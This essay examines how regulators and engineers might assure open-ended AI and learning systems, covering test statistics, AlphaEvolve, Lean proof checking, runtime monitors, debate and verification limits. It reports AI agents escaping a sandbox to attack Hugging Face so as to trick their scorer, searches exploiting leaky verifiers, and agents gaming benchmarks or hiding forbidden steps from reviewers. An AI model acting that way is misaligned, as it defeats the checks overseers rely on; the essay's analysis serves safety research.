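Suppose a company wants a wheeled robot to inspect pipes in a chemical plant. It trains the steering agent with a program like POET, which keeps generating new floor layouts and obstacles as the agent improves. After some months the company picks one agent, freezes its parameters and asks the plant's safety authority to accept it. Researchers already freeze agents this way. Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an agent that learns in simulation and then runs with a fixed policy on live traffic data, without communicating with pilots.

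On the product route, the authority tests the agent and ignores the months of invention that produced it. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) worked through a similar case in simulation in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. They used AMLAS-RL, their method for building a safety argument around a system that learns by trial and error. The simulated vehicle had to deliver goods while avoiding an obstacle and eight zones that might damage its cargo. It trained on random layouts, not on an evolving curriculum. An independent team tested the trained system under a plan the developers hadn't seen.

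| Measure | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 random trials | Independent team's 500 random trials | Independent team's 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 in a mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

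The vehicle passed on random layouts but missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues recommend revising the training and test plans. Even the passes are weaker evidence than they appear. A true success rate anywhere from about 57% to 63% could easily produce 602 successes in 1,000 trials, and an average of 15.5 steps doesn't rule out individual missions that exceeded 20.

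The independent team found the weakness because someone thought of starting near the obstacle, but testers might not think to try steam on the sensors or a hose left across a walkway. If the robot fails dangerously in one layout out of 10,000, 1,000 random trials have a 90% chance of missing that layout.

An agent trained on an open-ended curriculum of thousands of invented courses will also have picked up habits that its job doesn't call for, such as speeding up before a ramp, which could be dangerous if the ramp is wet. In conventional flight software, tracing code to requirements would expose such habits, but this doesn't work on a neural network. Tests also miss behavior they don't measure. Imrie and colleagues imagine that their vehicle learns always to drive in reverse, which would satisfy all three requirements but might still damage the goods.

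Whether a test record is enough to certify an agent depends on the target failure rate. By the 3/n rule, about 3,000 missions without a dangerous failure would show, with 95% confidence, a rate below one in 1,000. A plant that keeps people out of the robot's way might accept that, and the record would stay useful as long as the plant, like the agent, didn't change much. Showing a rate below one in a billion would take about three billion such missions, far too many to run.

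On the process route, the authority would look at how the company made the agent:

- the reward function and the rules for admitting new layouts
- a log of every layout and of the agent's results on it
- the training and test plans, and proof that the test team worked independently
- the performance of agents from earlier runs.

Outsiders may soon be able to check parts of the training process with little effort. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a way to audit a training run using quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour and occasional demands to replay training. A verifier can also confirm whether particular data went into the run. In tests on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the method added little work for the trainer.

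The authority can know that the company followed its procedure without knowing whether the robot is safe. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) makes this point about cryptographic proofs of training, which can establish that a developer ran the prescribed algorithm faithfully but not that the model performs well on new data. *Training Under Challenge* (2026) likewise separates certificates about how well training met its mathematical objective from evidence about the task.

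Evidence about a training process is a weaker guide to its products the more open-ended the process is. Approving the POET algorithm would have covered both the walker that shuffled along in a crouch and the one that learned to stand up, although the two might fall in quite different ways.

The authority could try to judge the process by the safety of the agents it has already produced. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for development methods, 98 runs would all have to produce safe agents before the chance that the next agent is unsafe fell to 1 in 100. The formula also assumes that the next agent resembles the earlier ones as much as they resemble one another. An open-ended process breaks this assumption, since its later products are harder to predict from the early ones.

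The company would have learned little from a clean training record alone, but its testers can still use the log to focus their limited trials where the agent is most likely to fail. If the program never generated a wet floor, they can test the agent on one. If the agent trained for weeks on courses with ramps, they can check how it behaves on the plant's ramps.

### Learning assurance as a mixture

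Learning assurance, aviation's approach to machine learning, covers both the training process and its product. EASA wants evidence that developers have corrected errors in the process and that the trained component performs as required. It justified this combination in its September 2026 paper, writing that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

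EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report with the company Daedalean, arranges the development steps in a W, made of two Vs. The first V ends when developers verify the learning, and the second ends when they verify that the model meets the requirements on the aircraft's hardware.

The compiler methods carry over directly to the step between the two Vs, where engineers convert the trained model for the aircraft. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) explains that this conversion must not change what the model computes. The frozen network serves as the original, so engineers can either prove the converter correct or check each conversion against it. Either method would show that the robot runs the agent that the testers examined, but not that the agent is safe.

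If a certificate covers both the training process and its product, strong evidence about one can make up for weak evidence about the other. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) proposes scoring projects out of 100 with a weighted sum over four processes, including development and verification. With equal weights, a project that scored 40 on verification and 100 on the other three would total 85, which counts as "strong assurance". A minimum score for each process would prevent this.

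Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) handle the mix of process and product evidence more carefully in the safety argument templates they wrote for the UK's defence research laboratory. For a sensor that uses machine learning, they treat confidence from real and simulated trials separately from confidence in the development process. They also ask the assessor to write down "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, and to answer each one.

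A shared simulator would be one defeater for the inspection robot. If the company trains the agent in a simulator that gives wet floors too much grip, and the testers use the same simulator, that error will make both the process evidence and the product evidence look better than they should. Framatome avoids this problem by building its verifier separately from its generator. The robot's testers would need a simulator from another source or tests on a real wet floor.

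### What freezing gives up

A robot whose software is frozen at approval discovers nothing afterward. If the plant installs a new kind of walkway and the robot gets stuck on it, the robot will keep getting stuck there until someone updates its software. Aviation developers have to freeze their systems because EASA doesn't allow learning in service.

The search can continue in the laboratory during approval, so approval mainly delays the use of new discoveries rather than stopping them. If the company finds a better agent every week and approval takes six months, the robot's agent will be about 26 versions behind when it starts work. That delay matters little for inspecting pipes, but it matters more for a system that users want for its future discoveries, such as a defence against attackers who adapt.

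*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that certifying a snapshot taken before deployment suits such systems poorly, because they may change afterward. It proposes safety arguments that link every claim to its evidence and assumptions, and that can be strengthened or overturned by evidence from operation. This would help even with a robot that had stopped learning, because the plant around it changes. If the robot kept learning, though, the evidence from operation would arrive only after each change had taken effect.

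It would be faster to follow Leroy's logic and approve the checker instead of the search. The FDA's change plans for medical devices come close to this. The agency reviews the tests once, and the manufacturer then runs them on each new version. For the robot, the authority could approve a set of trials, including some hidden from the developers, and let the company install any frozen agent that passes. The trials would be far less reliable than a proven validator, so the authority would have to restrict the arrangement to places where a robot that wrongly passes can't do much harm. The agent in use there would lag behind the best one in the laboratory by the length of the trials, perhaps a few weeks.

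## Can open-ended search be limited to proposals that are checked separately?

An open-ended system can be allowed to propose anything without being allowed to act on its proposals. Approving the inspection robot's trials instead of the program that trains it is one use of this design, which has four parts. A generator produces candidates and can be as inventive as its developers like. A sandbox runs the candidates where they can't affect anything outside it. A checker accepts or rejects each candidate, and the generator must have no way to alter the checker. A gate releases accepted candidates and is the only route to the outside world.

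If proposals are checked separately, an assessor needs evidence about the sandbox, the checker and the gate, but in principle none about the generator. The same applies to a compiler when a validator checks its output. The assurance then depends on the checker, and some results have no good one. In medicine, the checker is a clinical trial, which can take years.

### Programs that AlphaEvolve proposes

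AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses this design to search for better computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how a user supplies a working program and a function that scores any new version of it. The system then repeats a loop:

1. It draws an earlier program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. Language models read these programs and their scores, and propose a change to the code.
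3. Evaluators run the changed program and score it, starting with easy tests and moving to harder ones only if the results look promising.
4. The program and its scores go into the database.

A language model's foolish suggestions do little harm, because a program that doesn't work gets a poor score. Relying on these scores limits the system to problems that a computer can evaluate, so Novikov and colleagues exclude any that need manual experiments.

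Google uses several of AlphaEvolve's results, including a formula for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. Borg uses the formula to rank only machines that it has already found to be free and able to run the job, so a bad formula could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine unable to run it. Engineers scored candidate formulas in a simulator on past workloads, tested the best one on recent workloads that the search had not seen, and then released it across the fleet. Measurements after the release showed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, which would otherwise sit idle.

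When AlphaEvolve rewrote something more delicate, the new version could be compared with the original, as a compiled program can be compared with its source code. It sped up FlashAttention, a heavily used piece of AI software, by 32%. A program compared each proposed change with the original code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. AlphaEvolve also changed an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips. That change had to pass verification that the circuit still did the same job, and the chip's designers checked it too.

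These are good examples of assurance for an unpredictable search, but Google's engineers had picked tasks where either the surrounding system made a bad answer harmless or an original version defined the right one. Neither condition is met as readily in a power grid. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system helped a neural network find feasible grid settings in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. An operator would still need a way to catch infeasible settings in the remaining cases, up to 12%, before anyone applied them.

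Since 2026, any Google Cloud customer has been able to run AlphaEvolve on its own code (InfoQ, *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service*, 2026). The customer writes the scoring function, and the last step in Google Cloud's instructions is to deploy the winning code in production. Writing a good scoring function is hard. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering constraints they hadn't known they needed to state. Researchers who used AlphaEvolve to design monitors for Google's Gemini models found that results on fresh data lagged behind the score AlphaEvolve was optimizing, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) treats finding the cause as a normal part of the work.

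Sometimes the search exploits flaws in the checker. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and saw it exploit "leaky" verifiers. Suppose a solution must be a function that is positive everywhere, but the verifier tests it at only a thousand points. A function that is negative somewhere between two of those points would still pass if it is positive at every point tested.

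Georgiev and colleagues studied a problem about sets of points that contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction, a second AI system proved that it works, and a third turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for the third system, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

### Proofs that a small program checks

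Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify, did the checking in three dimensions. It turns a finished proof into an explicit chain of logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows the rules. The kernel examines only those steps, so a person, an automatic tool or an AI can search for the proof by any method.

The kernel establishes that a formal statement follows from its assumptions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) stresses that this doesn't show the statement means what its author intended. Suppose engineers want to prove that a train always stops before a red signal, but the formal version mistakenly covers only trains whose speed is both above and below zero. No train meets that condition, so the statement is true and Lean will accept a proof of it, even though the proof gives no evidence about how trains behave.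 *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that found hundreds of defects in sets of Lean test problems, including some of this kind.

Somebody therefore has to read the statement. This is much less work than reading the proof, because the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter, but AI has not done it reliably. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of the theory of machine learning, three false statements survived several rounds of AI self-review. The agent kept failing to finish the proofs and proposing more drastic rewrites until a human constructed counterexamples.

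An AI can also cheat by assuming what it is supposed to prove. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), which presents a large AI-written proof in quantum computing theory, adds five checks to Lean's own to catch such shortcuts. One looks for assumptions that resemble the conclusion. Another lists every axiom that a result depends on, which exposes steps that the AI skipped.

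Lean's kernel itself had bugs in 2026. According to *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026), an OpenAI model helped to find one, and adversarial testing by AI found three more. An OpenAI agent turned one of them into two ways of proving a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers fixed all four. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) reports that Lean had certified invalid AI-written proofs, including a widely publicised "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. It concludes that when machines produce proofs in bulk, most flaws will go undetected.

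That conclusion is too strong. Lean can re-check every stored proof automatically after each repair, so one discovered bug exposes all the proofs that relied on it, including those nobody had doubted. What remains is the risk from bugs that nobody has found yet, and here the defenders have a practical answer. For high-risk cases, among which it names unaligned AI, Lean's manual recommends a tool called Comparator:

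- Someone writes the statement to be proved in a trusted environment that the AI can't touch.
- Comparator builds the AI's proof inside a sandbox and exports it as plain data.
- Outside the sandbox, it re-checks that data and confirms that the proof is of the original statement.

According to Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, this guarantee assumes that the sandbox holds and the kernel is correct. If the user turns on a second, separately written kernel, only one of the two kernels needs to be correct, because a false proof would have to pass both.

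### Ten thousand proposals

Few checkers outside mathematics come near Lean's reliability, and a search gives a weak checker many chances to fail. Suppose each proposal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful and passing anyway, perhaps because 1 in 100 is harmful and the checker misses 1 in 100 of those. The chance that at least one of n such proposals gets through is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n.

Across 10,000 proposals, the chance that at least one harmful proposal passes the checker is about 63%. To keep that chance to 1%, engineers would need to cut the chance for each proposal from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in a million. Adding a second checker that also misses 1 in 100 harmful proposals would achieve this if the two checkers' mistakes were independent.

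This calculation treats proposals as random draws, but a search builds on whatever passed before. Suppose that 100 of the first 10,000 proposals pass because they are good, and one harmful proposal passes because it exploits a loophole. Each survivor then gets 100 descendants that copy its approach. Descendants of good proposals still pass 1 time in 100, since real improvements are hard to find. Descendants of the loophole proposal pass half the time, since reusing a loophole is easy. Leaving aside any new loopholes, the search develops like this:

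| Round | Proposals | Good ones that pass | Harmful ones that pass | Harmful passes as a share of proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 10,100 | 100 | 50 | about 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 100 | 2,500 | 1 in 6 |

After three rounds, 96% of the accepted proposals are harmful, though the checker hasn't changed and no part of the search is meant to cause harm. The independent second checker would still let through about 25 of the 2,500.

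The second checker works much better if engineers use it only at the end and never feed its results back, so the search can't learn the checker's loopholes. Google tested the Borg formula this way on unseen workloads. The number of proposals that leave the sandbox also matters, and Google released one formula rather than every candidate that scored well. In the example, an engineer who released one accepted proposal at random would have about a 1% chance of picking a harmful one after the first round but 96% after the third, so stopping early or starting several separate searches also helps.

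### Agents that went after the scorer

In July 2026 the generator, the sandbox and the checker all failed in a single incident. OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity problems, some possibly unsolvable, when the agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's request. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were responsible.

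METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, not to get the answers, which they could already fabricate. Multiplying the chance that the sandbox leaks by the chance that the checker fails is a valid way to estimate the risk of this architecture only if the two failures are independent. Here they weren't, because the agents left the sandbox in order to defeat the checker.

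In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR calls focusing only on secure test environments a "losing battle". Cotra says that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will look hard for new security holes. Cotra wants common, enforced standards and a science of training models that aren't motivated to cheat. If Cotra is right, an assessor can't ignore the generator, at least when it is a capable agent.

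Defenders of the architecture can reply that OpenAI hadn't really built it, since its monitoring was inadequate and the agents ran without the safeguards on its public models. OpenAI says it has since tightened isolation and monitoring. Better monitoring helps, but it doesn't answer Cotra's point about what more capable agents will do. A better reply is to restrict what the generator can use. The language models in AlphaEvolve return edits to a program and don't need tools, a network or days of uninterrupted work. A Lean proof can leave the sandbox as data that nobody ever runs. Such systems are much easier to contain than agents whose task is to break into things.

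A human reviewer is usually the last safeguard, and people are poor at catching rare faults. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each of 10,000 proposals will work for 83 hours and may see only one bad proposal, by which time approving them has become a habit. Airports partly address this problem by inserting fake threats into X-ray images, which keeps screeners alert and measures how much they miss. Engineers could plant faulty proposals in the same way.

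Planting faults won't help when the material is too large or too difficult for people to judge. The investigators of the July incident had six days to review more than 70,000 messages and files, so they relied on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. Cotra said they don't think that agent deceived them, but they can't confirm it. Sheth and colleagues accept that human overseers may misjudge complex artifacts, but argue that people should still set the standards.

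### Monitors for systems that must act at once

Because there is no time for a reviewer to check the decisions of a moving car or aircraft, engineers can build the check into the running system. A simple monitor watches a complex controller and can hand control to a simple fallback. Salako and Muhammad describe the version for self-driving cars, called doer, checker and fallback. The doer plans the driving, typically with machine learning. The checker approves each plan, rejects it, or switches to the fallback, which brings the car to a state of minimal risk, for instance by stopping.

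The timing of the switch matters most, because the monitor has to hand over while the fallback can still recover. At every step, it checks whether the fallback could recover from the state that the doer's next command would lead to. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and takes a tenth of a second to react. It covers 2 metres while reacting and 25 while braking, so the monitor must step in before the gap shrinks to 27 metres. If it does, the car won't hit the obstacle, whatever the doer commands.

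The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry a monitor of this kind for the human pilot, whose behaviour nobody can certify. The system continually predicts the path an automatic recovery manoeuvre would follow, and takes over only when that path is about to meet the ground. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots who had passed out or become disoriented. An open-ended flight controller could in principle work under a similar monitor, though EASA's rule against learning in service would still forbid it.

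The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the monitor's assumptions. On a wet road the car may decelerate at only 4 metres per second squared and need 52 metres to stop. A monitor that assumes a dry road will intervene 25 metres too late, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second, or 50 kilometres an hour. The monitor also covers only the hazards that engineers specified, so a controller that never hits anything could still frighten a cyclist off the road.

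False alarms are also dangerous, since a car that brakes for nothing on a motorway may be hit from behind. They are hard to count, too. As Salako and Muhammad point out, if the car brakes and nothing bad happens, nobody knows whether braking was necessary, so engineers have to reconstruct from the logs what would have happened otherwise. In their made-up example, a monitor raises two false alarms and misses two hazards in 50,000 decisions. A monitor that decides ten times a second would make those four errors in 83 minutes.

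### Guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI

Two research programmes try to build checkers for AI systems far more capable than today's driving software. David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, among them Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, set out one in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect what lies outside it, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes. A verifier then has to produce a certificate, which others can check, that

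P(the outcome is acceptable, given the system and the world model) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the risk that people are willing to accept. The wet road shows where this can fail. The certificate may be perfectly valid while the world model contains the wrong friction. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that world models will be uncertain, and want the model to include that uncertainty. A monitor that allowed for a wet road would then brake earlier, at the cost of more false alarms.

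By 2026 verifiers had improved greatly, since AI could write machine-checked proofs of results at the frontier of mathematics, two of them within hours or days according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. World models of hospitals or cities, and specifications of what should never happen in them, had not made comparable progress. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that complex biology, clinical medicine and social science often lack a clear evaluator that is easy to run. Safeguarded AI, a British government programme that Dalrymple led, has funded work on the framework for applications such as electricity grids, where the physics is well understood and engineers already write down the limits.

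The Scientist AI proposed by Bengio and colleagues would rely on a trustworthy judgment instead of a formal proof. One component generates theories to explain what it observes, and another uses those theories to answer questions, both with explicit probabilities. As a checker, the system would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes serious harm and block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. It is meant to have no goals, so it should have no reason to side with the agent it is checking, as another capable agent might.

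If the threshold allowed actions that each carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, the chance of at least one serious harm over 10,000 actions would again be 63%, so the threshold has to fall as the number of actions rises. An agent that searches for actions whose risk the checker underestimates would raise that chance further, as the loophole proposals did. Somebody also has to define harm for the system in words. No regulator is publicly known to have accepted either a Scientist AI or a guaranteed-safe system for a high-stakes use.

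## What if checking a new result is as hard as producing it?

Letting a system propose freely while something else checks its proposals is practical only if checking them is much easier than finding them, which is sometimes the case. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that solving a sudoku means trying many candidates against the rules, but anyone can quickly check a filled-in grid. The blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives a more extreme example. A computer can confirm the factors of a product of two 1,000-digit primes in a split second, but recovering them from the product is practically impossible. Formal proofs are similar, since a proof checker only has to follow the steps that somebody else found.

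In each case the answer is a single finished object, and the rules for judging it are complete. Safety claims are rarely like that.

### Claims about every input

A claim that a program never does harm covers every input it could receive. A program that takes just two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion of them a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all.

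Mathematical reasoning can sometimes cover all of a program's inputs at once, but no method works for every program. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. The same limit applies to harm. Imagine a perfect checker that could decide whether any program ever deletes a hospital's records. We could add an instruction that deletes the records to the end of any harmless program P. The new program would delete them exactly when P stops, so the checker could decide whether P stops, which Turing proved impossible in general.

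An authority can work within this limit because it doesn't need a verdict on every program. It can accept only those that somebody has proved safe and reject the rest, including some safe ones. Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle the question can always be answered for them. But a single kilobyte of memory can be in about 10^2466 states, far too many to examine one by one.

In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, whoever trains a model can hide a flaw in it that no feasible amount of testing on inputs will reveal.

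Faults in physical designs may also go unnoticed for years. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and two broke up in the air in 1954 because repeated pressurisation had weakened their cabins. Investigators reproduced the failure by repeatedly pressurising another Comet in a water tank until it burst. Engineers can simulate years of wear in weeks this way, but only the kinds of wear they have thought to test.

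### The dispute over whether checking is easier in general

Contributors to the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, have argued over how far the sudoku example generalises. Sceptics argue that P versus NP doesn't show that checking is generally easier than finding, though people often draw that conclusion from it. P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists think the answer is no, but NP contains, roughly, only the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so that answer wouldn't apply to other problems. For some of those, checking can be harder than finding. For example, it is easy to write a program that stops, but no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it stops.

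One reply is that whoever produces a result should also have to show why it is right. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but it is hard for anyone else to tell that the product has exactly two prime factors unless they are given those factors. Engineers often avoid hard checking problems by restricting what they accept. Many websites don't let users enter raw HTML, the code that web pages consist of, because ruling out harmful code in it is difficult, so they accept a simpler format that is much easier to check. A regulator who rejects anything submitted without adequate evidence follows the same policy, but this could exclude an open-ended system's best products if neither the system nor its developers can explain why they work.

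Those who think checking is easier than producing also point to ordinary experience. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. Sceptics answer that nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. Writing secure software may be easier than confirming that a particular program is secure, especially if its author was trying to hide something.

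The defenders' best point is that a checker can have help. Finding a bug in a large program is hard, but confirming one that somebody else has found is usually much easier. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike relies on this in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where one language model writes the code, another points out possible bugs, and a person judges whether they are real. Sceptics reply that confirming and fixing one bug after another never shows that none are left. They add that when a critic is right but nobody can tell, people will seldom find out. The defenders would look for such cases in areas where the truth eventually comes out. For example, if two experts disagree about whether a program has a security hole, one of them can settle it by breaking in.

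The two sides are partly applying different standards. The defenders make a good case that checkers can often give people who delegate work a reasonable chance of catching bad work, which is what they need. But certifying a flight controller requires grounds for believing that no catastrophic fault remains, so there the sceptics are closer to the truth unless the developer can supply a proof or something nearly as good.

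### What checking involves in different fields

How much this matters depends on what a check consists of and what happens when it is wrong.

| Main way of checking | Example | Time for one check | Cost of a wrong acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A theorem written in Lean | Seconds to hours | Results that build on it lose their support until someone repairs it |
| Simulation | A flight controller | Hours to weeks | A crash in conditions that the simulator got wrong |
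| Quick experiment | An enzyme meant to break down a plastic | Days | Wasted laboratory work, if nobody has used it outside the laboratory |
| Long trial | An artificial hip | Years | Pain and further surgery for patients |
| Expert judgement only | A plan for AI safety research | Hours, with no later result that settles the matter | Years of work on the wrong problem, or trust in a safeguard that fails |

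The times are approximate, and quick checks can also mislead, as disputes over claimed new materials show. But slow checks let a mistake spread before anyone can detect it. In 2010 DePuy recalled a metal hip implant after records from British patients showed that about one in eight needed another operation within five years. By then, surgeons had implanted roughly 93,000 of them.

A single product can need several kinds of check. Engineers can estimate a wing's lift in simulation, but they have to bend the wing thousands of times to learn how it ages. With an open-ended system, nobody knows in advance which kinds of check the next product will need. An authority might approve a system because a proof checker examines all its theorems, but the system might later propose enzymes, which a proof checker cannot test.

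AI is also likely to improve fastest where checks are quick, because developers can train a model on any task that a computer can score. Where checks are slow, proposals may arrive much faster than anyone can test them. For example, a company with 1,000 promising hip implant designs and money for two trials has to rely on judgement for the other 998.

### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested such judgement in AI safety research by measuring whether AI models can tell which of two proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each group of proposals on their own, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points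 apart with strong confidence.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with that researcher on 60% of pairs, while Baig and colleagues estimate that other human experts would agree on 77%. Other frontier models' scores started at about 41% and were within the range that guessing could produce. Two of the models that scored near chance at judging proposals, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents.

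Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question. On those pairs, models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on that. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

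The 77% human figure also needs caution, because it comes from pairs of proposals chosen for being clear. Before discussion, researchers agreed with colleagues outside their own pair only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Each researcher was given about six minutes to read a proposal and four to discuss it. The labels record which proposals researchers preferred, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would have worked. With 92 pairs of proposals, the margin of error for each model is about 10 points either way. So *TASTE* is good evidence that current models can't stand in for expert reviewers on this task, but weaker evidence that the reviewers are right.

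AI does much better on safety work that benchmarks can score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten known failures of language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small model, and improved them for up to 48 hours. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved every one. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

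The agents' best methods beat every idea from 28 experienced safety researchers on the seven failures for which those researchers made proposals. The comparison favored the agents because each researcher had up to eight hours to devise a method and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which inflates it. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

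That division leaves people with the hardest checking problem. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods didn't generalise, so people have to find several good measures of a failure before the search is worth running. The method doesn't cover failures that nobody has thought to measure. A monitor also caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others built training data that imitated the benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the reviewing software.

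### Debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a weak judge to supervise a stronger AI. Two copies of a capable system argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The judge doesn't have to find the flaw in a bad argument, because the other debater has an incentive to point it out. The proposal depends on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

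Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether AI debate helps people correct their judgments, in five experiments with 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Those who read a debate and then answered the same question again improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. People who heard from a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for the wrong answer, didn't improve. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

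Those are real gains, but with only two answers to choose from, random guessing would have been right half the time. Even the weighted votes were wrong in about a third of cases. That accuracy might be enough to give an AI useful feedback in training, but it is far too low for approving a drug or an aircraft.

Results for AI judges were mixed. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. When every judge was a copy of the same model, judges in the minority who were right gave up their answer more often than those who were wrong corrected theirs.

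Debate seems to help an AI judge when the AI arguing before it is better at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks that AI's claims. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model solved a programming or logic problem, and a critic, another copy of it, argued for or against the solution before a weaker model judged it. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mostly by stopping it from accepting wrong solutions. Both conditions held in those three pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the study covered only problems whose answers a computer can check.

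Training with debate tests the judge harder, because the models learn whatever persuades it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the trained model learned to exploit its mistakes, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution and earned whatever reward the solver lost, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

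The critic also fooled the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but it also prevents the critic from explaining complicated flaws. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They could detect the problem and confirm that the limit worked because they had the correct answers. Developers who used debate to train a model on safety research would have no correct answers to check against.

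Stronger systems may be harder to oversee in any case. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate. In all four, overseers succeeded less often as the gap in ability between overseer and system grew.

### Breaking the task into pieces

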